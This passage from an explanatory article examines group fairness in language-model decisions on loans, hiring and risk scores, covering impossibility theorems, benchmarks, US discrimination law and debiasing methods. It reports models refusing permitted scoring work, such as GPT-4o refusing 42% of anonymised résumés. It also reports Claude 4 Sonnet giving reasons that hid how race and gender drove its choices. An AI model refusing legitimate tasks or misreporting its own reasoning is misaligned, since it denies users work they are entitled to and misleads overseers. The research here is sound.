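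Asking for equal rates in the prompt runs into a similar difficulty. A model that receives one file at a time can't track how often it has given each group the positive label, so it can't correct a gap. In one example from Cherepanova and colleagues, the prompt told the model to give women and men the positive label with equal probability, but the model gave it to 23% of women and 35% of men.

Models do much better when the people they should treat equally appear in the same prompt. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the claimants also had different stories, which Lukk rotated among the groups so that no group had better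 ones overall, the gap was $121. With one claimant from each of four racial groups, an equal share is $2,500, so the larger gap is about 5% of a share.

Lukk's explanation is that models recognise the first kind of prompt as a test of bias and behave accordingly. A simpler possibility is that an equal split is the obvious answer to four identical requests. Either way, equal treatment within one prompt is poor evidence of equal rates across thousands of separate prompts.

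### Who applies, and who repays

The same model can have equal approval rates at one lender and very unequal ones at another. Suppose it approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their group. At a lender where half the Greens and half the Blues are qualified, it approves 45% of each. At a lender where 30% of Greens and 60% of Blues are qualified, it approves

0.10 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 31% of Greens and 0.10 + 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 52% of Blues.

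The gap is now 21 points, although the model has not changed. Equal opportunity can change too. If qualified Greens have long credit histories at one lender and short ones at another, the same model may correctly classify most of them at the first lender but misclassify many at the second.

A developer who tunes a general-purpose model doesn't know which lenders will use it, who their applicants will be or how many will repay. Lenders themselves learn who repaid only months or years later, and only among the applicants they approved.

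Cherepanova and colleagues likewise argue that any language model free of stereotypes may still produce unequal rates, because the groups may differ in how often they have the outcome. Xian and colleagues say it is unclear whether reducing a model's social biases improves group fairness, and they treat the two as separate problems.

### How a gap survives without the group label

Deleting the protected attribute from the file, or teaching the model to ignore it, leaves the proxies. Suppose a model never considers group and approves 70% of salaried workers and 30% of hourly workers. If 30% of Greens and 60% of Blues are salaried, the approval rates are

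Greens: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 42%
Blues: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%.

The 12-point gap is the difference between the groups in how common salaried work is (30 points) multiplied by the difference salaried work makes to approval (40 points). It disappears only if one of those differences is zero. With many proxies, the effects can add up or partly cancel out.

Several weak proxies together can also reveal a person's group almost as clearly as a label would, even under a rule against using names and postcodes. In a pool of applicants that is half Green and half Blue, a certain occupation, marital status and pattern of working hours might each be twice as common among Greens as among Blues. If these traits are independent within each group, the odds that someone with all three is Green are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

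Xian and colleagues deliberately use such inferences. They ask the model to guess a person's race from the rest of a census record, once assuming a high income and once assuming a low one, and use the guesses to correct the final decisions. They note that the group is easy to infer in some text datasets, including short biographies.

Gaps remain when researchers delete the attribute, which fits this account. GPT-3.5 still had a 27-point gap on the Adult census data without the line stating each person's sex. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* removed race from the same dataset, and the equal opportunity gap of the base model Gemma-2-2B, with eight solved examples in the prompt, fell from 12 points to 8. This is weak evidence, because the model was right only 58% of the time and guessing would score 50%.

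A gap that arises through a proxy is not necessarily a mistake. If salaried workers in both groups repay more often, a lender has a reason to consider whether an applicant is salaried, and a model that ignored this would make worse predictions. Per-answer tuning is poorly suited to deciding whether such a gap is a mistake, because a rater who sees one file will usually find it reasonable to consider the applicant's job.

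### Where the cut-off falls

Zero-shot scores are often poorly calibrated, so the share of qualified people among those who score 0.7 may be well above or below 70%. One reason, according to Xian and colleagues, is that a model's training text may differ from the population in the task. They advise refitting the scores on labelled cases before using them. People who ask for zero-shot decisions have usually skipped that step, so a cut-off of 0.5 may not correspond to a 50% chance of repayment.

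The error can also differ between groups. If a model's scores are accurate for Blues but 0.05 too low for Greens, then under a cut-off of 0.5, a Blue needs a 50% chance of repaying to be approved and a Green needs 55%.

Even a change that affects everyone equally can widen the gap. Suppose a new prompt wording lowers every applicant's log odds, log(r/(1 − r)), by 0.4. Everyone who previously scored between 0.50 and about 0.60 now falls below the cut-off. If 20% of Greens and 8% of Blues were in that range, the Greens' approval rate falls by 20 points and the Blues' by 8, so the gap grows by 12 points.

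For the same reason, some common measures of bias are a poor guide to rates. In one test, *DeFrame* (2026), a study of how wording affects bias, compares groups by their average log odds of a favourable decision. A difference of 0.4 could change a fifth of a group's decisions or none, depending on how many people are close to the cut-off.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a question's format affects bias scores. The researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from the stereotype benchmark BBQ in 22 formats, and ran each format five times. The formats differed in how they listed the answer options and in whether the model had to answer before or after explaining itself. For a typical model and category, format accounted for 55% of the variance in the bias score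 on questions with enough information to answer, and 61% on ambiguous ones.

These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because chance alone would produce about 19% with 22 formats and five runs each. The remaining variance is random variation between runs, so the figures do not show that format matters more than the choice of model. The scores themselves are more informative. On questions about sexual orientation that had a clear answer, the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 in one format and 0.005 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first score suggests a moderate bias against the stereotype, and the second suggests none. In the rankings that Tang and colleagues show, models often moved between the top and the bottom as the format changed.

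Lukk found a similar instability in decisions about money. The models favoured minority claimants when rating each request separately, but disadvantaged some of the same groups when ranking requests side by side. A developer who tuned a model to remove the first pattern could make the second one worse.

### Do stereotype benchmarks predict fair decisions?

Developers nevertheless need some quick way to check their tuning, and Paraschou and colleagues describe BBQ as the standard one. The best available test of whether its results carry over to decisions comes from Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, who evaluated eight tuned models on 12 datasets. They converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means fairer. The table shows BBQ and three of the more consequential tasks:

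| Model | BBQ | Recruitment | Clinical questions | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Llama 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

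Across the eight models, the BBQ score has a correlation of 0.88 with the score for recruitment and 0.78 with the score for clinical questions, but −0.86 with the score for legal cases. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias does not transfer predictably from one field to another.

The strong correlations mostly reflect the difference between three small Llama models and five much larger ones. Among the five larger models, the correlation between BBQ and recruitment is only 0.33. A buyer choosing between leading models would therefore learn little about hiring from their BBQ scores, although the scores help separate these models from very weak ones.

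The reversal on legal cases probably stems more from poor performance on the task than from bias. The Llama models scored 12% to 25% on an accuracy measure for that task, while the closed models scored 46% to 60%. Refusals also distort the scores, because the evaluation counted empty answers as unfair. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in one mental health dataset.

The recruitment test was also a counterfactual one, so even a perfect correlation with BBQ would leave approval rates among real applicants unmeasured.

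*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, from May 2026, measured stereotypes in language models and also tested the same models for group fairness on records of real people. One model, VaultGemma-1B, was trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training example can influence a model. The paper compared it with two ordinary Gemma models. On a test comparing more and less stereotyped sentences, where 50% is neutral, VaultGemma-1B scored 58%, and the other two scored 63% and 64%. On a test about gender and occupations, it scored 50%, and the others scored 59% and 62%.

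This improvement did not carry over to the Adult records. The models' zero-shot gaps there were small, but that is weak evidence of fairness because their accuracy was close to chance. When the researchers added solved examples, the ranking of the three models depended on how many there were and how they were chosen. On the COMPAS records, all three models defaulted to a single prediction.

The study is therefore a weak test of the link between stereotypes and decisions, especially because none of the three models had gone through alignment tuning. A convincing test would reduce stereotyping by different amounts in competent models and compare their error rates on real records.

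### Bias with no stereotype to begin with

Models can also treat groups unequally when there is no stereotype for tuning to remove. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025; ICML 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The player fills jobs in an imaginary city, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one candidate from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player tries to make as many successful hires as possible and learns immediately whether each hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

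The conversation contains all the earlier hires and their results, so these are not zero-shot decisions. The game shows what can happen when a model keeps a memory of its own decisions.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how far each group was confined to particular types:

SI = 2 − average of H(p_g), where H(p_g) = −Σ p_gj log₂ p_gj.

Here p_gj is the share of group g's hires that went to job type j, and the average covers all groups and games. The stratification index SI is 0 when every group is spread evenly across job types and 2 when each group works in only one. Random hiring gives 0.25 because a group gets only about ten jobs per game, so chance makes the spread uneven.

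| Player | SI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

An early success is enough to start the sorting. If the first Tufa doctor does well, the model tends to hire more Tufa doctors, so it never gets evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. As with the borderline loan files, the expected reward is the same whichever candidate the model picks. Here it is 0.9, so a segregated city and a mixed one both produce about 36 successes in 40 rounds.

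The invented names could have had associations, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the same groups ended up in the same jobs in each game. For most models, the pattern of groups and jobs varied between games about as much as it did for people, which suggests that early results produced the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning repeated the same pattern much more often, so a preference for certain names or list positions may explain part of its score.

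Models with better BBQ scores stratified their hires more. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, whose hires were about as mixed as random ones. Haiku may have failed to learn from the results, so its low index is not good evidence of fairness. But the stronger models did not learn much that was true, either. In a version where each group really was best at one type of job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

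The effect could be weaker in real hiring than in the game, because candidates have qualifications and employers wait months to find out whether someone is good at a job. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment. The sorting also weakened when success was rare, since failures led the models to try someone else.

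*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also reports that stereotypes emerged among groups of AI agents that started from neutral conditions. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives some reason for caution about such findings. It cites an audit in which most reported group effects among AI agents vanished or reversed under proper controls, and it attributes one large effect in its own experiment mainly to the agents losing nothing when they gave points away.

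Wu and colleagues found that instructions to be fair and appeals to equality sometimes helped. The most effective remedy they tried was adding diversity to the goal, so that the model's success depended on the whole set of hires as well as on each one. Almost all the models except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would.

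## Can one model be fair by every definition?

No model can meet every common standard of group fairness when the groups have different base rates. Even a model that predicted perfectly would approve the groups at different rates. People also disagree about which standard matters and whether a person's group should ever affect a decision. These two problems explain some of the differences between groups described in earlier sections, but several of the worst failures are unfair by every definition in use.

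### Why the standards conflict

A lender wants to know what share of the people it approves are qualified. This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. A model has predictive parity if its PPV is the same in every group, so that an approved Green is as likely to be qualified as an approved Blue.

PPV, the base rate and the two error rates are linked by simple counting. Suppose N people apply and a share p of them are qualified. The model correctly approves TPR · pN people. For each correct approval it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken approvals by the (1 − p)N unqualified people gives

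FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Now suppose that half the Blues and a quarter of the Greens are qualified, and that PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group. Then the false positive rates are

Blues: (0.50/0.50) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20
Greens: (0.25/0.75) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 ≈ 0.07.

| | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and approved | 40 | 20 |
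| Unqualified and approved | 10 | 5 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 5/75 ≈ 7% |

An unqualified Blue is three times as likely as an unqualified Green to get a loan, so equalized odds fails. The lender can close that gap only by giving up something else. If it approved 15 unqualified Greens instead of 5, only 57% of its Green approvals would go to qualified applicants. If it instead lowered the false positive rate for Blues to 7% while keeping their PPV at 80%, it could approve only 27% of qualified Blues. Equal approval rates don't help either. If the lender approved 50 people from each group, at least 25 of the approved Greens would be unqualified.

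### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain the argument over whether the risk tool COMPAS was racially biased. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and a tool with equal PPV for groups with different base rates must have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

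The base rates account for much of the difference that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, equal PPV would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. These errors can harm defendants. For example, if a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.4 years longer in the group with the higher rate.

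Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group. Among Greens who score 0.7, for example, 70% are qualified, and the same holds for Blues.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
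- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, b, so

b = b·x + (1 − b)·y, which rearranges to b(1 − x) = (1 − b)y.

If x and y are the same for both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of b only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the model predicts perfectly. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two exceptions, and that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of them. The result applies to both human judges and algorithms.

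For yes-or-no decisions, the equation allows one more exception, though real lenders are rarely cautious enough to meet it. A model that never approves an unqualified person has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it rejects some qualified people.

The theorems don't prevent a model from passing a counterfactual test. A model that ignores names will pass a name swap whatever the base rates are. The theorems also don't prevent a model from meeting one or two of the standards. In the example above, PPV and the true positive rate were both equal across groups.

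### What should a model do with a person's group?

Since a model can't meet every standard, someone has to choose, and the choice depends on what fairness is for.

One view is that models should treat people identically whatever their group. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, associates this view with consistency and impartiality. On this view, a lender wrongs an applicant if it rejects them to improve a group total, even if the total improves. Rozado recommends removing sex, ethnicity and, where feasible, names from the model's input, while still monitoring results by group.

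People who favour equal outcomes reply that the qualifications reflect unequal chances. If one group had worse schools or fewer chances to build a credit history, a model that ignores group membership will carry the old disadvantage into its decisions. They argue that fairness can require giving some weight to group membership until the disadvantage is gone. Rozado presents group fairness as the view that such unequal treatment is sometimes necessary. But a lender can often narrow a gap without considering anyone's group. For example, it could stop requiring three years in the same job if another sign of reliability works as well and excludes fewer Greens.

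Another objection to identical treatment is that some differences between groups are relevant to the decision. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give examples from US law in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 counted any difference in treatment as a fault.

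Disability is the clearest case of conflict between definitions of fairness. In hiring experiments, Wang, Shen and Thaler found that tuned models penalise disabled candidates. They point out that US norms on race and sex centre on equal treatment, whereas the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 emphasises reasonable accommodation. An employer who gives a blind applicant the same on-screen test as everyone else treats her identically but learns little about whether she can do the job. Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest this difference in norms as one possible reason why tuning had the worst results for disabled candidates.

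Tuned models seem to favour identical treatment when asked about fairness directly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions such as whether to try to recruit more Black university teachers, more white ones, or neither. They argue that models often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. Prompting a model to decide whether a distinction was justified before answering beat the other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The score used in this comparison counts only questions for which the researchers consider a distinction correct, so a model could do well by always making distinctions, though a separate score penalises needless ones. The answer key also treats extra effort to recruit from an underrepresented group as correct, which many supporters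 of identical treatment would dispute.

### Judging a 13% preference for women

The tuned models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiments chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men. Whether this is fair depends on which of the three views one takes.

Someone who favours identical treatment would consider a preference for either sex unfair. In Rozado's 2026 experiments, 20 models choosing between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion or a loan, picked the woman 56.4% of the time. Removing the candidate's sex from the file may only partly remove this preference. When Rozado deleted the line stating gender but kept the names, the figure fell only to 54.1%. For undesirable outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, the preference nearly disappeared, with the models choosing women 48.7% of the time.

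The boost that tuning gives women did not depend significantly on how many women already worked in an occupation. It would therefore help women in fields they dominate as well as in engineering, where someone who wants to correct past disadvantage might welcome it. It is also a weak remedy. If 20% of equally qualified applicants are women, choosing women at 1.13 times the rate of men raises their share of hires to only about 22%. Human employers in the comparison studies already favoured women slightly at the first stage of hiring, so it is not clear what disadvantage the models would be correcting there.

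People who think differences are sometimes required would ask whether sex is relevant to the job. It seldom is, and a preference for women in nearly every occupation is not a response to special circumstances. They would probably reject this preference too, unless an employer had a lawful and specific reason to seek more women.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that roughly match this dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), disparate treatment is intentional harm motivated by race, sex, disability or another prohibited ground. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy harms a group disproportionately and without justification, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, in a case about a power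 company whose hiring criteria excluded many Black applicants and were not closely related to job performance.

Unequal results alone don't make an employer liable. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person suing can win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm. Under federal employment regulations, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the earlier example, the Greens' approval rate is half the Blues', so the same rates in hiring would fall below that threshold. With a 13% preference for women, men's selection rate would be 88% of women's, which is above the threshold. But that preference depends on the candidate's sex itself, so it looks more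 like disparate treatment. A court would still have to decide whether an employer that used the model intended to discriminate.

Avoiding liability for disparate impact can create liability for intentional discrimination. New Haven's fire department discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites the case as evidence that disparate-impact rules push employers towards decisions based on race. It concludes that the federal employment regulator's guidelines are unconstitutional, and that employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October, the regulator had sent the White House a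 proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree points out that the change in enforcement does not amend the statute, so private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims.

### Could a model learn people's sense of fairness?

If no formula can settle the matter, developers might try to train models on human judgments instead. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models match human judgments in *Fair Like Us?*, using problems about dividing goods. In a typical problem, the model is one of four pirates and must say whether its share of a treasure is acceptable. It values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that it values at $73. This share is proportional because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. A stricter requirement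 is that the division be envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own.

The researchers gave the models the same questions that 150 people had answered. The seven models in the main comparison matched the individual human answers between 55% and 67% of the time, and more advanced models did no better. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people answered yes 73% of the time and the models 25% to 63%. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did but accepted other divisions less often.

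Han and colleagues conclude that the models apply stricter standards of fairness. Some of this strictness may be self-interest, since the models were judging their own shares. In an analysis of three models' written reasoning, about 31% of responses considered only the model's own payoff. People also disagreed with one another, so even the best single answer to each question would not have matched everyone, and the agreement figures should be judged against that limit.

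Fine-tuning on the human answers helped little. The model Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mostly by copying the most common answer instead of distinguishing fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3 lost over 40% of its accuracy on questions about swapping shares. The researchers blame the small dataset, so a larger one might work better. But a model that gives one answer per question can't represent a divided public. The fair-division problems also leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are central to the dispute over hiring and lending, so the results don't show whether models are stricter than people about race or sex.

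### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further than the theorems in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They argue that developers cannot make a general-purpose language model fair by even one demanding standard, because it serves too many groups and purposes.

They argue that a model can't be unaware of sex or race, because these characteristics appear throughout its training text and models can infer them from what a person writes. Deleting them everywhere would also do harm, since a doctor may need to know a patient's sex even though a lender should ignore a customer's. They also argue that a general-purpose model has no single population on which to check its error rates.

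Models that are fair individually can also be unfair when a company combines them. Suppose two models each approve half the Blues and half the Greens, and an applicant needs both approvals. If the models approve the same Blues but their decisions on Greens are independent, 50% of Blues and only 25% of Greens get both approvals.

These are good reasons to distrust any claim that a model is fair in general, but "impossibility" is a strong word for them. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically or measure how far a model can partly satisfy the existing definitions, and that new definitions might avoid the difficulties. They also see promise in tests for specific uses, and suggest that models may eventually be able to follow instructions to apply the right standard in each context.

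Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, start from the same difficulty and propose rules about process instead of outcomes. Developers would study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Companies that use the models would test them in their own setting, where they know who the applicants are. This division of work seems sensible, though Raman and colleagues accept that information alone does not guarantee anyone will act on it.

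Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, put more of the blame on poor testing. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompts that varied the characters' sex and religion, and counted stereotyped words. With a 5% limit, the model failed for all four combinations of sex and religion when continuing a story but for none when writing a personnel memo. They want researchers to report their prompts, settings and treatment of refusals in a standard form, so that others can compare results. That would make the evidence more useful but would not settle which fairness standard a lender should adopt. The story and memo results may also both be correct, which would support Anthis and colleagues' point that fairness in one use is weak evidence of fairness in another.

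Most decisions in this field's experiments are narrow, such as whether to approve a particular mortgage. A bank knows its applicants and can choose a standard of fairness, so the difficulty of making a model fair in every setting does not excuse unfair mortgage decisions.

### Which failures are only a matter of definition?

On the Adult census records, even a perfect model would predict high incomes for more men than women. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. But base rates explain only part of GPT-5's 26-point gap between men and women. Some of the rest may be needed to meet another standard, such as predictive parity. Conventional models were more accurate with a gap of only 18 points, however, so at least 8 of GPT-5's 26 points were avoidable without losing accuracy. GPT-5 was also 32 points less likely to identify a high-earning woman than a high-earning man,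 and about 22 of those points were avoidable in the same way.

GPT-3.5's results on the same records were worse, because they failed every standard in a way that disadvantaged women. The published accuracy and error rates imply that its predictions of high income were right about 71% of the time for women and 55% for men, so women's records needed stronger evidence to get that prediction. It also predicted high incomes for fewer women and identified a smaller share of the women who had them. Improving one measure would not have required worsening another, unlike in the cases the theorems describe. All of these gaps would have narrowed if the model had dropped its weakest predictions of high income for men.

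GPT-4 Turbo fails still more clearly when it approves Black mortgage applicants at a lower rate than white applicants with the same finances. This violates identical treatment and adds to a historical disadvantage, and neither the nature of a loan nor the repayment data justifies it. The 6% penalty for disabled candidates in hiring fails on similar grounds. Accommodation may require an employer to treat a disabled applicant differently to judge her properly, but it does not justify marking down an equally qualified one.

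Some people would defend preferences for women and Black candidates as a correction, but nobody defends favoring a candidate for being listed first. When choosing who should get a desirable outcome, the models in Rozado's 2026 experiments picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger advantage than being a woman gave.

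## What happens when fairness is built in for the decision at hand?

Remedies designed for a particular decision often greatly reduce the gaps between groups, even when the model itself stays the same. Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy but the least dependable. Methods that use records of real applicants, or matched versions of the same medical question, look more promising. Their success suggests that general alignment tuning fell short more because it lacked a fairness target and suitable data than because the model wasn't capable enough. But most of these methods are designed for only one definition of fairness, and some achieve it by violating another.

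### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early and broad test of instructions at Anthropic, reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model invent decisions that people might ask a chatbot to make, such as whether to grant a visa, approve a mortgage or offer a job, and kept 70 after discarding flawed ones. Each decision is posed as a question where "yes" is the good outcome for the person. They wrote a version of each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Claude 2.0.

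A group's discrimination score is in effect its average log odds of "yes" minus the average for the comparison person, a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50% chance of "yes", a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance.

Without any fairness instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. The researchers then added short statements to the end of each question, and two worked especially well. One told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other said that a technical quirk had forced the system to include the full profile, and asked the model to decide as if those characteristics had been removed. With either statement, the average score was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. Asking the model to think aloud about avoiding bias also reduced the differences.

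The statements changed little else, since the new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones. The questions have no right answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Claude 2.0 could evidently disregard a person's group when asked, but its tuning had not led it to do so by default. Tamkin and colleagues guess that this may be because the people who rated answers during training had different preferences from the average US voter, or because the model overgeneralised from training prompts meant to counter racism and sexism.

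Confidence in these instructions should have been lower from the start, because the score varied about as much with the style of the question as with the choice of instruction. Emotional wording increased the differences, and a formal list of facts reduced them. The questions were also only a paragraph long, and in the main version they stated the person's race and gender outright, so the model could easily identify what to ignore.

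### The same instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work in prompts closer to what a company would write. They varied the names on 111 real IT résumés to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One was a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study.

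In short prompts, the four open models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added an employer's name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points. The models also favoured women over men, generally by smaller margins.

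Part of this growth occurs because many more candidates were near the cut-off between acceptance and rejection in the realistic prompts. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the short prompts but only 40% in the realistic ones. At an 87% acceptance rate, a 2-point gap is a difference of about 0.18 in log odds. The same difference would produce a gap of roughly 4 points at a 40% acceptance rate. So the realistic details probably did strengthen the preference, but by less than the jump from 2 to 11 points suggests.

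The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of similar size in favor of Black candidates and women remained after the researchers deleted the Meta careers page's passages about diversity, which might have explained the preference.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing strong technical fundamentals and leadership, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

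A newer study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), used no company description and still found that instructing models to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference. Five models scored 60 résumés, converted to the standard Japanese format, under male and female names. On average, a woman's name added 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's preference for women from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.31 to 0.24, but increased Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.07 to 0.13.

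Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect. This was almost guaranteed, because the two versions differed only in the name. A real résumé may also mention a women's college or a fraternity, which a placeholder for the name would not remove. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time when the name was missing. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a clash with the model's content safety filter.

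### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations. They first ran the model on invented texts about people from different groups. The difference between the average activations for two groups gives a direction for race and another for gender. While the model reads a résumé, the researchers then move its activations to a neutral point along each direction:

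v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u_d⟩ − b_d) u_d, taken over d = race and gender.

Here v is the original list of activations, u_d is the direction scaled to length 1, and ⟨v, u_d⟩ is how far v lies along that direction. The neutral point b_d is halfway between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 4 along the race direction and white candidates average 2, the edit sets every candidate's value along that direction to 3. The researchers apply the edit to every token in every layer.

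The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1. It also worked when race could only be inferred from the résumé. To test this, the researchers removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white university such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit mostly eliminated that preference, even though its directions came from texts with explicit signals such as names. The success of a race-specific edit suggests that race was a large part of the effect, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

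This result is better evidence about the models' ordinary decisions than the mortgage experiment that pushed activations by 40 times the normal racial difference. When the researchers removed information about race and gender, the gaps disappeared. The models had therefore been using that information to choose candidates, despite instructions not to. But the gaps favoured Black candidates and women, so they don't look like old prejudices that survived tuning.

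The edit has side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B also became much more lenient in the realistic prompts, accepting 67.0% of candidates instead of 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even if race and gender each had a 12-point gap, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would add only 12 points to the average. A company that used the edit would need to reset its standard for offering an interview.

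### Four ways to equalise approval rates

The remedies above try to make a model ignore a person's group. They don't aim at equal approval rates. Cherepanova and colleagues targeted the rates directly, using census and credit records. They assumed that a user has almost no labelled data, and allowed themselves 50 cases with known outcomes for checking accuracy. They tried four methods:

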